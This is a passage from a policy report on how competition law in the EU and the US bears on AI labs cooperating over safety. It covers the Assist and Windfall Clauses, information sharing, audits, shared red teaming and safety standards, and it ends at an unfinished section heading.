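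A pact among all the leading AI labs would have fitted neither zone, but that didn't make it illegal, since many lawful collaborations fell outside the zones. The agencies could still bring a case against a collaboration inside a zone in extraordinary circumstances, and private plaintiffs could always sue.

On 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The FTC said the guidelines were no longer reliable and advised companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies objected that the guidelines took no account of technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms, and that they risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes".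 The FTC's commissioners approved the withdrawal by three votes to two. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), Bedoya defended it as necessary because the advice was out of date.

The withdrawal did not change the Sherman Act or the case law on it, and the Department of Justice said that a separate statement on sharing information about cyber threats remained in force. But companies lost the safety zones and the worked examples. Earlier the same year, Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the antitrust laws allow, in a request that Felstead quotes.

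On 23 February 2026 the agencies, now under the Trump administration, opened a public inquiry into a replacement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance. The agencies asked which topics and technologies needed guidance. Their examples included joint licensing, pricing algorithms, data sharing and labour collaborations, but not AI safety. Comments were due by 24 April.

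Some of the replies made recommendations that would help AI labs if the agencies adopted them. The International Center for Law & Economics recommended restoring the 20% zone and adding a 25% zone for joint research. It also wanted the agencies to confirm that they would look favourably on joint safety standards that stay open to everyone on equal terms. The leading labs would probably be too large to qualify for either zone, so the recommendation on standards might help them more.

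The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, then head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, said that any leading lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. In mid-November most of the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption for AI, and several were still asking for guidance. The agencies do not appear to have published replacement guidelines by December 2026. With new guidelines, labs could learn which agreements the government would not challenge, but only Congress could stop private plaintiffs from suing over those agreements.

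## Could labs lawfully promise to help the leader or share the winnings?

The Assist Clause commits a lab to helping a rival that is about to build AGI, and the Windfall Clause commits it to giving away part of its profits if they become enormous. These promises are easy to make because the lab may never have to keep them. In Europe, though, companies can break competition law by agreeing on something they never carry out.

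### What OpenAI promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It did not say who would judge those odds or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to qualify.

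The aim was to prevent a last-minute race with no time for precautions, and the 2013 race model illustrates how this might work. Suppose that three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5, that everyone knows these figures, and that each team values a rival's success half as much as its own. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it can adopt a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the second team drops out, the leader is 1.3 ahead and can adopt complete safety. The second team is better off too, because it was going to lose anyway and now faces no risk of disaster. If the third team drops out instead, the risk stays at 20%. In this example, the promise works only if the leader's closest rival keeps it.

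### When does a promise become an agreement?

Article 101 covers only coordination between companies. Hua and Belfield concluded that OpenAI's clause would fall outside it as long as OpenAI's decision was truly unilateral.

The risk increases if other labs publish matching promises. If each announcement looks like a reply to the last, the European Commission may conclude that the labs are using them to reach an understanding. Hua and Belfield cite a case in which container shipping lines publicly announced future price increases. In 2016 the Commission took the view that this breached Article 101, although it had found no direct agreement or secret contact between the companies. Each line may have learned from the announcements what the others intended to do, and so had less reason to compete.

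The case is weaker support than it first appears. Hua and Belfield's main text says the Commission "has held" that such announcements can amount to an agreement, but their footnote describes the Commission's view as preliminary. The shipping lines were also announcing prices that customers would soon have to pay, whereas an Assist Clause reveals much less about what a lab will do in the near future.

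European law allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, so a lab could still read OpenAI's Charter and adopt its own version of the clause. But Hua and Belfield advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to do this, or to seek any understanding with them about the clause. This makes the clause harder to spread, because a lab can't safely ask its rivals to make the same promise.

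Labs could break the law as soon as they agreed to adopt the clause. In a case involving the energy company Eni, the EU's General Court held that the Commission only had to prove that companies had a common intention to fix prices, not that prices had risen or even that the companies could have raised them. Labs that agreed to help whichever of them came close to AGI could therefore be liable even if none of them ever came close.

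### Joining the leader

If the trigger is met, a lab that wants to keep its promise could do research with the leader, set up a joint company with it, or merge with it. It could instead slow down or change direction by itself.

For joint research, the easiest legal route is the EU's research block exemption, a regulation that declares certain research agreements lawful in advance. Hua and Belfield applied the 2010 version. To qualify, companies had to do the research with a joint team, hire someone else to do it, or divide the work between themselves. They could not stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields or, with some exceptions, limit output or sales.

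A promise to "stop competing" is hard to reconcile with the bar on limiting output. An agreement to lend a lab's researchers to the leader for a joint project might qualify for the exemption. But if the lab also agrees to sell fewer of its own models, the whole agreement could lose the exemption, because this kind of restriction can't be removed to save the rest.

Market share is another obstacle. If AGI turns out to be an improvement on existing AI, the two labs' combined share of the existing market cannot exceed 25%. A leader with 20% and a helper with 10% would be over the limit. Hua and Belfield thought the leader would probably have a strong position in earlier AI technologies, so the combined share might be too high whichever lab joined it.

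If AGI instead creates a completely new kind of demand, there is no existing market in which to measure shares. The exemption then covered the research and the first seven years of sales, as long as the agreement didn't eliminate effective competition in innovation. Hua and Belfield expected AGI to fall somewhere between these two cases and advised checking an agreement against both tests.

The Commission replaced the regulation with a new version that applies from 1 July 2023 until 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*. Agreements that met only the old conditions had two years to adjust. The 25% limit for competitors remains, but the way companies calculate their shares has changed, according to Mondaq's copy of the article. If last year's sales don't represent a company's true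 position, it should use sales from the last three years. Companies can also take research spending and capabilities into account.

This could matter for AI labs, whose sales can change greatly within a year. A lab might be small by revenue but very large by research spending. Counting research would probably make it harder for two leading labs to stay under the limit.

The European Commission's (2023) regulation creates another difficulty for a cautious leader. If research partners don't plan to exploit the results together, they should give each other access to any existing know-how that is indispensable for using those results. They may charge for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it. A leader that accepted help to make AGI safer might therefore have to give its helper access to the knowledge needed to build AGI.

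### Help that arrives late

A research agreement that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be lawful, but the labs then have to assess its effects on competition. Hua and Belfield used the Commission's 2011 guidelines, which it revised in 2023. Under those guidelines, joint work on an entirely new product was likely to cause competition problems if each company could have developed it alone, they joined forces when already close to launching it, and no other company could still compete seriously.

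OpenAI's trigger describes almost the same situation. When a leader has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, its closest rival may well be near success too, and there may be few others. The clause therefore applies when an agreement would remove the most competition. The 2013 model also suggests that the runner-up's help matters most, and the runner-up is the company a regulator would most want to keep competing.

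If AGI grows out of existing products, the labs' current market position also matters. A combined share above roughly 40–50% may raise concerns. Regulators also ask how closely the two companies compete and whether newcomers could challenge them. Hua and Belfield thought newcomers were unlikely to do so, because advanced AI development was already hard to enter.

Two labs are in a better legal position if neither could have built AGI alone. One might have the computing power and the other the researchers. Working together doesn't reduce competition between them, because neither was going to launch a competing system. But labs in this position are probably years from AGI and can't yet know which project will come close first.

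A restrictive agreement can still qualify for an individual exemption under Article 101(3) if the labs can prove that its benefits meet the four conditions. The benefit here would be a safer, better-tested system. The Commission's guidelines provide some precedent for counting such improvements. In one example, two engineering companies jointly develop a car part to reduce fuel consumption, and the Commission concludes that the gain to consumers would probably outweigh the harm to competition.

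That gain comes directly from the companies' joint work, though. Hua and Belfield thought it would be much harder to prove that labs had made AI safer by ending their race. Competition authorities usually assume that rivalry produces better and safer products, so the labs would need evidence that here it does the opposite. Theoretical models of AI races would help explain the argument, but their results depend on assumptions that a regulator could easily dispute. Hua and Belfield suggested also relying on ordinary cost savings, which labs can prove and quantify more easily.

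The agreement must also be indispensable, so the labs can't justify it if outside inspections would make AI just as safe. When regulators weigh the benefits, they look mainly at the people who use the product. This approach fits AI poorly, because AI can also harm people who never bought it.

The last condition is that the agreement may not eliminate competition. Hua and Belfield called this a catch-22, because the agreement does more to end the race as more labs join the leader but also becomes less likely to be lawful, and it would probably fail the test if every lab joined. They proposed a compromise in which enough labs cooperate to make the race much less intense while a few serious competitors stay outside. They expected this to happen anyway, because some companies would ignore the clause.

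That compromise may satisfy the law without doing much for safety. A competitor strong enough to reassure the Commission would probably also worry the leader. The compromise works better if the remaining competitors are also careful, or if they are far enough behind to give the leader some time but close enough to keep its prices down.

### Slowing down alone

A lab can avoid most of these problems by acting without the leader. It could move its staff from AGI to safety or applied research, slow its own work, or put employees on leave. None of this breaches Article 101 if the lab decides alone, but discussing the timing or method with the leader can make it a breach.

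This makes the lawful version of the clause less useful. The leader can take more time over safety only if it knows its rival has stopped, and the easiest way to find out would be for the rival to tell it. A lab could instead announce its decision publicly, but it would need a good reason unrelated to influencing competitors. The lab also couldn't ask the leader to spend the extra time on testing in return. The Charter mentions case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI seems to have expected that it would eventually have to negotiate.

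Labs that agree on the clause now and carry it out years later face another risk. The Commission can treat connected actions as a single and continuous infringement if they belong to one overall plan, if each company meant to contribute to it, and if each knew or could have foreseen what the others would do. Hua and Belfield warn that the Commission could treat the agreement to adopt the clause and any later help for the leader as one such infringement.

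Suppose two labs agreed on the clause in 2027 and one helped the other in 2034. The Commission has five years to impose a penalty once an infringement ends. If it treated the agreement and the help as one infringement, the five years would start only when the help ended, and the fine could reflect the whole period. Each lab could also be liable for the other's conduct during its own participation. To reduce this risk, Hua and Belfield advise labs to let each participant decide how to carry out its promise and not to discuss the rules for doing so. They concede that labs may need to know that others share their goal to trust one another.

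For labs that can't avoid working together, Hua and Belfield recommend starting as early as possible and leaving serious competitors in the field. They also prefer that a helper keep its researchers and move them to related work, such as AI safety, instead of closing its AI business, so that it could still return to the race. They admit that preserving competition contradicts the clause's main objective.

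Hua and Belfield did not analyse American law, but under that law too, a lab is safest if it decides on its own to stop work. Promising a rival that it will stop, with no joint project to justify the promise, could count as a naked restriction.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the Windfall Clause, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the full proposal in *The Windfall Clause*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever reached an unprecedented level. The paper's rough threshold is annual profits of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

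They offered a payment schedule as an illustration. It works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit:

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At the time of the report, no technology company would have owed anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits above 0.1%. The 1% rate is partly meant to get a company and the charity receiving its money used to small payments before large ones fall due. Small payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant the promise to be binding.

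In one of their examples, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. (All figures are in 2010 dollars.) It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of gross world product. It pays 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

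O'Keefe and colleagues then estimated what this promise would cost a company that signed in 2019. They assumed a 1% chance that the company would reach such profits by 2060 and then pay $488 billion every year forever. Because the payments were so far off, they reduced their value by 10% for each year of waiting and got an expected cost of about $650 million. The more usual way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives nearly $1.1 billion. Either figure is small for a large technology company. O'Keefe and colleagues compared their estimate with the roughly $414 million that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, although Gilead's figure was for one year and theirs covered all future years.

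The cost is low only if a company signs early. A company that expects to make trillions has much more to lose, so O’Keefe and colleagues described the project as time-sensitive. They thought a company might accept the cost because the promise would please employees and customers, and might make governments less likely to tax or nationalise the company.

### Would sharing profits weaken the race?

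In theory, a lab that shares in a rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat that rival. But O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause mainly to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs to AI. They came closest to making this argument about racing when they answered the objection that the clause would discourage innovation. They expected that effect to be small, but added that strong incentives to innovate are not always good if the public bears the harm.

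The race model from 2013 suggests that it matters who receives the money. In the earlier example, three teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and care only about their own success, and one race in three ends in disaster. Making the winner give a tenth of its gains to people outside the race would not change that risk, because it would reduce the gain from cutting corners and the loss from an accident by the same proportion.

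Now suppose that the losing teams value the gift as much as receiving the whole tenth themselves. Winning is then worth 0.9 and losing to a successful rival is worth 0.1, so enmity falls from 1 to about 0.89. Each team raises its safety level from 2/3 to 0.75, and the risk of disaster falls from 33% to 25%. The assumption is generous because the clause would spread the money around the world, leaving the losing labs very little. The clause would have this effect only if the people at those labs cared a great deal about everyone else.

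The clause could also make the race more dangerous if only responsible labs signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would move their money to companies that had not signed, making a public-spirited company less likely to win. They tentatively proposed paying the charity in shares instead of cash. A company could then give new investors preferred shares, with a claim on its profits that came before the charity's. They wrote that the clause might not be worth pursuing if bad incentives proved unavoidable.

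### Could a company lawfully sign it?

Company law must allow directors to give the money away before any question of competition law arises. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests and gifts to charity must be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, courts there have used the tax rules as a guide, which limit a company's deduction for gifts to 10% of its taxable income. Under the illustrative schedule, a company's gifts would exceed 10% once its profits passed about 1.9% of gross world product.

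O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should consider what the promise was expected to cost when the company made it. They compared the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options were eventually worth more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay from a company valued at $100 million earlier in 2005, but nobody could have known then how much they would be worth. The comparison seems reasonable, though they acknowledged that no court had considered a contract quite like this one.

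Competition law causes fewer problems for the Windfall Clause than for the Assist Clause. A company can sign the contract with a charitable trust, and Hua and Belfield explain that Article 101 would not apply as long as the trust didn't sell goods or services itself. American regulators have been fairly relaxed about companies donating jointly. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the FTC has acknowledged that joint social responsibility projects can benefit society without harming competition.

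The difficulty arises if a lab will sign only when its rivals do, because the labs might then make a side agreement, even an informal one, to all adopt the clause. Hua and Belfield call this an "agreement to agree". A promise to give away profits doesn't restrict competition by itself, but a company might hold back its sales or research to stay below the threshold. The side agreement would then indirectly limit output.

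Under the illustrative schedule, a company would have little reason to avoid the 1% threshold, because it would keep 80 cents of every additional dollar of profit above it. Hua and Belfield thought a company might still avoid the threshold because crossing it would attract political attention or alarm investors. But they thought the agreement was unlikely to break the law. The Commission would have to show that the agreement was likely to reduce competition, and European courts have rejected such claims when they were speculative.

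Labs could reduce the risk further by signing separately. Hua and Belfield suggest that labs that want more protection add a commitment to their articles of association to honour the clause in good faith. Directors who deliberately avoided the threshold would then be breaching their duties to the company.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed paying in shares to protect signatories from losing investors, but this creates its own competition problem. A fund that held shares in several labs and could vote on their boards could coordinate what the labs did. Hua and Belfield thought this would be easy to avoid by giving the fund very limited powers or setting up a separate fund for each lab. O'Keefe and colleagues had already recommended non-voting shares.

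### Belfield's earlier objection

Belfield's unpublished manuscript of March 2019 was titled *From Tech Giants to a Tech Colossus: Antitrust Objections to the Windfall Clause*. Part of its argument can be reconstructed from the 2020 report's answer to an objection about the "Colossus Claim". Hua and Belfield later cited the manuscript and this part of the report together.

The objection is that a company that signs the clause seems to be saying it may soon be enormous. Critics might dismiss this as hype, but politicians might believe it and examine the company more closely, or even try to nationalise it. A company could attract this regulatory attention even if it signed alone and broke no law.

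O'Keefe and colleagues replied that signing should suggest a windfall was unlikely, because directors have a duty to shareholders and should be less willing to give a windfall away the more likely it is. They also pointed out that technology leaders already talked openly about the extreme benefits AI might bring. The first argument may be too clever to reassure a suspicious politician, and they conceded that the public might not reason this way. In any case, a company openly trying to build AGI could hardly avoid this attention by refusing to sign.

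### What became of the two promises

The Assist Clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the same wording and example trigger. It also seems to have survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, which compares versions of the restructuring, appears to list the "stop-and-assist commitment" among the commitments OpenAI kept, along with the rest of the Charter. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause for any rival.

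OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile begun to describe cooperation differently. In April 2026 its chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five principles for the company but did not mention the Assist Clause or say whether the Charter still applied. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) summarised his approach as giving everyone access to AI so that power would not be concentrated in a few hands.

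Altman's statement is looser than the Assist Clause because it has no trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. It also describes several developers waiting until they have solved a problem together, which would require competitors to coordinate in a way that one company's promise to help the leader does not. OpenAI's 2018 promise was less risky under Article 101.

No leading lab appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues designed it. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which predated their report and limited the first investors' returns to a hundred times what they had put in. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. In his principles, Altman still hoped for prosperity that everyone would share, but he did not promise any particular portion of OpenAI's profits. He suggested that governments might need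 to consider new economic models.

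## Could labs share safety information, set standards and check on each other?

Besides the Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause, Hua and Belfield examined twelve forms of cooperation that labs could start immediately, such as reporting accidents or agreeing on a common test. Companies in many other industries already cooperate in these ways. Hua and Belfield thought labs could lawfully adopt most of them in Europe if they were careful about what information they shared and who handled it.

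### The fourteen forms of cooperation

| Form | What labs would do | Legal risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause | Stop competing with a careful rival that nears AGI, and help it | Labs may be agreeing to compete less, both when they adopt the clause and when they carry it out | Decide alone; don't persuade rivals to adopt it; help in ways that preserve output and innovation |
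| Windfall Clause | Give away part of any enormous profits | A pact to adopt it might discourage labs from growing | Sign separately; design the payments so that growth still pays |
| Secure enclaves | Agree how to use protected areas of hardware and software where programs run in isolation | A common standard might exclude competitors | Same as for benchmarks |
| Mutual monitoring | Inspect each other's precautions | Inspectors may learn a rival's secrets | Use an independent inspector; share only what the inspection needs |
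| Shared red teaming | Attack each other's systems to find weaknesses | Either side may reveal technical secrets | Confine the information to a separate team; share the minimum |
| Incident sharing | Tell each other what went wrong in safety tests | Recent incidents may reveal research plans | Publish the reports, or have a third party pool and anonymise them |
| Compute accounting | Report how much computing power a major project used | The figures reveal a main cost, and perhaps future plans | Have a third party pool and anonymise them |
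| Communication and advance notice | Keep in regular contact, and warn rivals before publishing or releasing something | Labs reveal future plans and may agree on a delay | Send the material to an independent body; give rivals no power to delay it |
| Staff exchange | Lend researchers to a rival | Researchers carry secrets in both directions | Restrict what they see and how either lab may use it |
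| Third-party auditing | Let an outside body inspect them | The auditor may pass secrets between rivals | Keep the auditor independent and the audits open to every lab |
| Bias and safety bounties | Pay people who report faults | A competitor reporting a fault may reveal its own methods | Share the minimum, or publish it |
| Standard benchmarks | Measure safety in the same way | Labs may shut rivals out of writing or using the standard | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms for everyone |
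| Standard audit trails | Keep comparable records of design, testing and operation | Same as for benchmarks | Same as for benchmarks |
| Publication and release norms | Agree how to handle research or systems that others could misuse | A rule against releasing something may restrict output | Offer voluntary guidance and expert advice |

An AI lab and a chip maker can usually design a secure enclave together without antitrust difficulty, because they sell products that customers use together. The arrangement becomes a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, only if competing labs then agree on a common standard.

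### Why exchanging information can be illegal

Competitors can reduce competition by revealing their plans to each other, even if they promise nothing. Suppose a lab is rushing to finish a model because it expects a rival to release one in March. If the rival reveals that its model won't be ready until September, the first lab can stop rushing, keep its prices up and put off improvements. A safety researcher might welcome the extra time for testing, but customers would wait longer for better products.

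European law prohibits competitors from reducing strategic uncertainty in this way. As an example of a restriction by object, Hua and Belfield cite the Commission's 2008 decision against banana importers, who had talked to each other before setting their weekly prices. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 against cardboard box makers who had given each other their latest prices on request, even though they had not agreed on what to charge.

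Prices, costs, sales figures and customer lists are potentially sensitive. A company's technology, research programmes and research results are too, and these include much of what labs might want to share about safety.

Sharing information carries less antitrust risk when the information is public or old. The Commission generally treated anything more than a year old as historic, though Hua and Belfield expected information about AI to go out of date much faster. Hua and Belfield also thought an exchange was unlikely to harm competition if the companies involved together had less than about 10% of the market.

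Combined figures are safer to share than individual ones. Suppose that five labs each tell an independent body how many serious faults they found last year, and the body publishes only the total, 30. A lab that found 12 learns that the other four found 18 in total, but not how many each found. This doesn't work with only two labs, because each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's.

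Monitoring requires sharing the kind of information that carries the most antitrust risk. To find out whether a rival is cutting corners on safety, a lab needs recent, confidential facts about that rival, and the most important rivals to monitor have large market shares. Hua and Belfield acknowledge this, which is why they keep returning to the idea of an independent third party.

### What can labs tell each other?

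Applied to typical cases, Hua and Belfield's reasoning gives roughly these results:

| Information | Usual risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A way for users to get round a system's safeguards | Low | Rivals can fix the same fault without learning the lab's plans |
| A method of testing for dangerous behaviour | Low | Each lab can apply it to its own systems |
| A past accident | Low to moderate | The details may show how the system works |
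| Test results for an unreleased model | High | They show what the lab will soon be able to sell |
| A computing budget | High | Computing is a main cost, and the amount hints at the size of the next model |
| A release date or development plan | High | Rivals can adjust their own plans to it |

Mondaq makes a similar distinction under American law. It treats reports of incidents, model weaknesses, malicious uses and defensive techniques as safer to share. It considers discussions of release timing, training spending, deployment conditions and the pace of innovation riskier, because they can affect what companies produce and when.

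Brundage and colleagues had given much the same warning in their 2020 appendix, which said competitors should be careful about exchanging information on prices, costs and market strategy. They added that a lab can break antitrust law as easily through a standards body or industry group as by dealing directly with a rival, and that unfairly excluding rivals from such a group can also be a problem. They advised labs to consult their lawyers first.

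A lab can often reduce the antitrust risk of sharing a safety report by leaving out commercial details. Suppose a lab's next model, due in June and trained with ten times the computing power of the last one, has helped a tester plan an attack on a power station. Other labs need to know what kind of request got past the safeguards and which defence worked, but not the release date or the amount of computing power. Competition law is unlikely to stop the lab from publishing the edited report, though publication might help attackers. A trusted body could instead circulate the warning privately, as long as it removed anything that revealed the lab's strategy.

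Hua and Belfield also thought that if the body's members gained a real commercial advantage from seeing the reports, it should admit any company in the industry that met reasonable criteria.

Labs can share what they have learned about measuring computing power without sharing the measurements. For example, two labs might agree on how to count failed training runs so that their public figures are comparable. Exchanging the measurements would reveal what each lab spends.

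Warning a rival about an upcoming release is riskier. OpenAI wanted more such communication after its experience with GPT-2, a language model it released in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. OpenAI wrote in its report on the release that it had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in reproducing the model, so it didn't know how soon withholding it would become pointless.

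A lab that warns another before releasing a system gives the other lab a chance to object that the system is dangerous, but also reveals its own plans. If the two labs then agree to postpone the release, they may have agreed to restrict output. Even if they don't agree to a delay, the conversation itself may have been illegal. Hua and Belfield suggest sending the information to an independent reviewer with published criteria instead.

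They also advise labs not to defend such warnings by saying they build trust, because a regulator would find that benefit speculative. A lab would have to justify the warning by its effect on security and show that it was likely to prevent misuse. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, considered building trust one of the main reasons for labs to communicate.

### Who should do the checking?

A rival lab is in some ways the best inspector, because its staff understand the technology and it has a strong incentive to notice lapses in safety. But it can also use what it learns to compete with the lab it inspects.

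Safety can count as a benefit under European law. In 1994 the Commission exempted a joint venture between the glass makers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. Mutual monitoring would have more trouble meeting another condition, that the restriction be indispensable. If a research institute could inspect the labs equally well, the labs couldn't show that they need to inspect each other.

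An outside auditor solves the legal problem only if it keeps the labs' confidential information to itself. Hua and Belfield cite AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that helped chemical companies run a cartel. The consultancy did not sell the chemicals, but a European court held in 2008 that it had broken competition law too. An auditor that told one lab about another's research would put itself and both labs at legal risk. An auditor could safely publish whether each lab had met the standard, or report on the industry as a whole.

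The labs can pay for the audits as long as the auditor works independently. Every lab should also be able to get an audit, at least if customers come to expect one. Otherwise the labs that control the auditor could keep a competitor off the market by denying it an audit.

This works less well if the auditor doesn't understand the systems, which Hua and Belfield recognised could happen. They advise that if only other labs have the necessary skills, the labs should sign contracts limiting what inspectors may see and how they may use it. Shared red teaming could work the same way, with the attackers in a "clean team" that doesn't tell its colleagues what it has learned.

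Such restrictions are hardest to keep when labs lend each other staff. Suppose Lab A sends an engineer to Lab B for six months to work on a joint safety project. The engineer needs to know some of B's secrets and may need to reveal some of A's. The exchange can be lawful as an ancillary restraint, but only if the project is lawful, could not go ahead without the exchange, and uses no more information than it needs.

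Hua and Belfield recommend training the engineer in competition law, keeping the engineer away from B's sales and strategy teams, and forbidding both labs to use the information for anything else. They doubt this would always work, since people who share an office talk to each other. After returning to A, the engineer would also still remember B's plans. As an alternative, they suggest that the Partnership on AI send its own staff into the labs and publish a regular "trust report" on how reliable each lab seems.

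Bounties for finding faults are among the forms of checking with the least antitrust risk. A member of the public who reports a flaw in a lab's software gives the lab no information about a competitor. Even if the finder works for a rival and has to explain which technique exposed the flaw, Hua and Belfield thought the explanation would probably be too minor to matter or would qualify for an exemption.

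### When does a standard shut out rivals?

A common safety test helps buyers compare products, but whoever designs it also influences what everyone else works on. Amazon has released benchmarks for logistics and Audi for self-driving cars. Hua and Belfield mention that Chinese universities and companies created the AIBench benchmarks, purportedly as a counterweight to MLPerf, which came mainly from American universities and companies.

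Companies can also write a standard that their competitors cannot meet. They might exclude newcomers from the discussions, keep the requirements secret, or own a patent that everybody needs. Hua and Belfield imagine a standard for audit trails that requires a particular program although others work just as well. Labs that had invested in another program would have to pay to switch, and safety would be no better.

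A voluntary standard that competes with several others will usually fall outside Article 101. One that is likely to dominate the industry can also stay outside it if it meets these conditions:

- Companies remain free to develop other standards, and to sell products that don't comply.
- All affected competitors can take part in writing the standard.
- The procedure is open and transparent, and treats participants alike.
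- Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The companies affected aren't always competitors. If soft drink makers choose a new material for their cans, for example, they should consult their packaging suppliers.

Hua and Belfield tested the Partnership on AI against these conditions. The Partnership published its advice for anyone to use, consulted the public, and did not require members to follow the advice. But it had no formal vote and did not explain clearly how it took comments into account. The engineering body IEEE had a more reliable procedure, with published rules, formal votes and a right of appeal. The Partnership's weaker procedure mattered because its members were so large that even non-binding advice was likely to affect the whole market.

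Participation can be open without everybody having a vote. In 1987 the Commission allowed a group of computer companies called X/Open to limit its membership, because admitting every willing company would have made the work unmanageable. A body that writes AI standards could similarly require technical competence, as long as it kept other companies informed and consulted them.

These safeguards make a standard easier to defend in court but may make it weaker, because a careless lab can ignore a voluntary standard. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did not make its members cleaner while they assessed themselves, and AI labs might do no better without outside inspectors. If an independent body published which labs had passed, customers could put pressure on the others. A government could also make the standard compulsory, so labs would be following a law instead of an agreement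 with their competitors.

Standards that forbid a release are the riskiest. Labs can offer each other guidance on publishing dangerous research, or share a panel of experts to consult, but if they agree that nobody may publish without the panel's approval, they may be restricting output by object. Hua and Belfield also feared that leading labs would abuse such a rule. It is often unclear which research is dangerous, so the leaders could be strict about a newcomer's work and lenient about their own.

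Labs would therefore have to consider milder options first, such as publishing a version with the dangerous parts removed or sharing the full version only with a trusted group. They would also need evidence that the restriction prevented attacks.

### A code for engineers instead of companies

A professional body like the American Medical Association would issue O'Keefe's code of ethics forbidding engineers to build unsafe AI, so the code wouldn't depend on an agreement between labs. A lab that wanted to build an unsafe system would have to find engineers willing to break the code.

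He identified three conditions under which an American court might apply the rule of reason to such a code: a professional body must issue it, it must not directly affect prices or output, and it must try to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work they are paying for.

AI fits the last condition well, since buyers can't easily tell whether a system is safe. The condition about output is harder to meet. A code that requires engineers to test a system before release affects how they work but doesn't limit how much labs can sell. Forbidding all systems above a certain capability looks much more like a limit on output. The engineers who banned price bidding in the 1970s also had a professional body and an argument about safety, but their rule directly affected prices.

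The code would also need a profession to enforce it. A doctor who loses their licence can't practise, but AI engineers don't need a licence to work. Unless employers or governments began to require membership of the professional body, an engineer could leave it and keep the same job.

### How far does the cybersecurity comparison go?

American companies have faced a similar problem with cyber attacks. A company that had been attacked could help its competitors by describing what happened, but its lawyers might worry about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued a joint policy statement to reassure companies. According to Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns and could greatly improve security.

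The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack, patterns that identify malicious software, and defensive measures. For example, a bank that finds malicious software in emails from a certain address can tell other banks to block that address without revealing what it plans to charge for loans.

The agencies relied partly on a 2000 letter in which the Department of Justice said it did not intend to challenge the Electric Power Research Institute's plan to help energy companies share security information. Under the plan, the companies would discuss only security, leave out prices and other commercially sensitive facts, and make no joint recommendations for or against particular suppliers. AI labs could adopt nearly identical rules for exchanging reports about faults and misuse.

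The comparison works best when the danger comes from outside the labs. If criminals discover how to make a chatbot explain the steps of a cyber attack, the same trick may work on several labs' systems. Labs can warn each other and fix their own systems without sharing their release plans.

The 2014 statement is less helpful when the danger comes from a new model's own abilities. A bank that receives a warning can block an attacker and carry on lending, but a lab that discovers its next model can help people build weapons may have to delay or redesign it. Warning its rivals therefore reveals something about its plans and may start a discussion about theirs. Mondaq concludes that the statement is a useful template for sharing information about technical threats but does not necessarily settle questions about capabilities, output, release timing or the pace of development.

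The statement also describes only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. Congress gave companies stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under this Act, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats or defences for cybersecurity purposes, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. He sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research by AI labs, but thinks it would be prudent for Congress to add an express exemption for AI, either in that Act or a new one.

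An exemption closely modeled on the 2015 Act would still not permit labs to fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange information about costs or future competitive plans. Two labs could report a dangerous fault to each other, but probably could not compare release schedules.

### What the labs built

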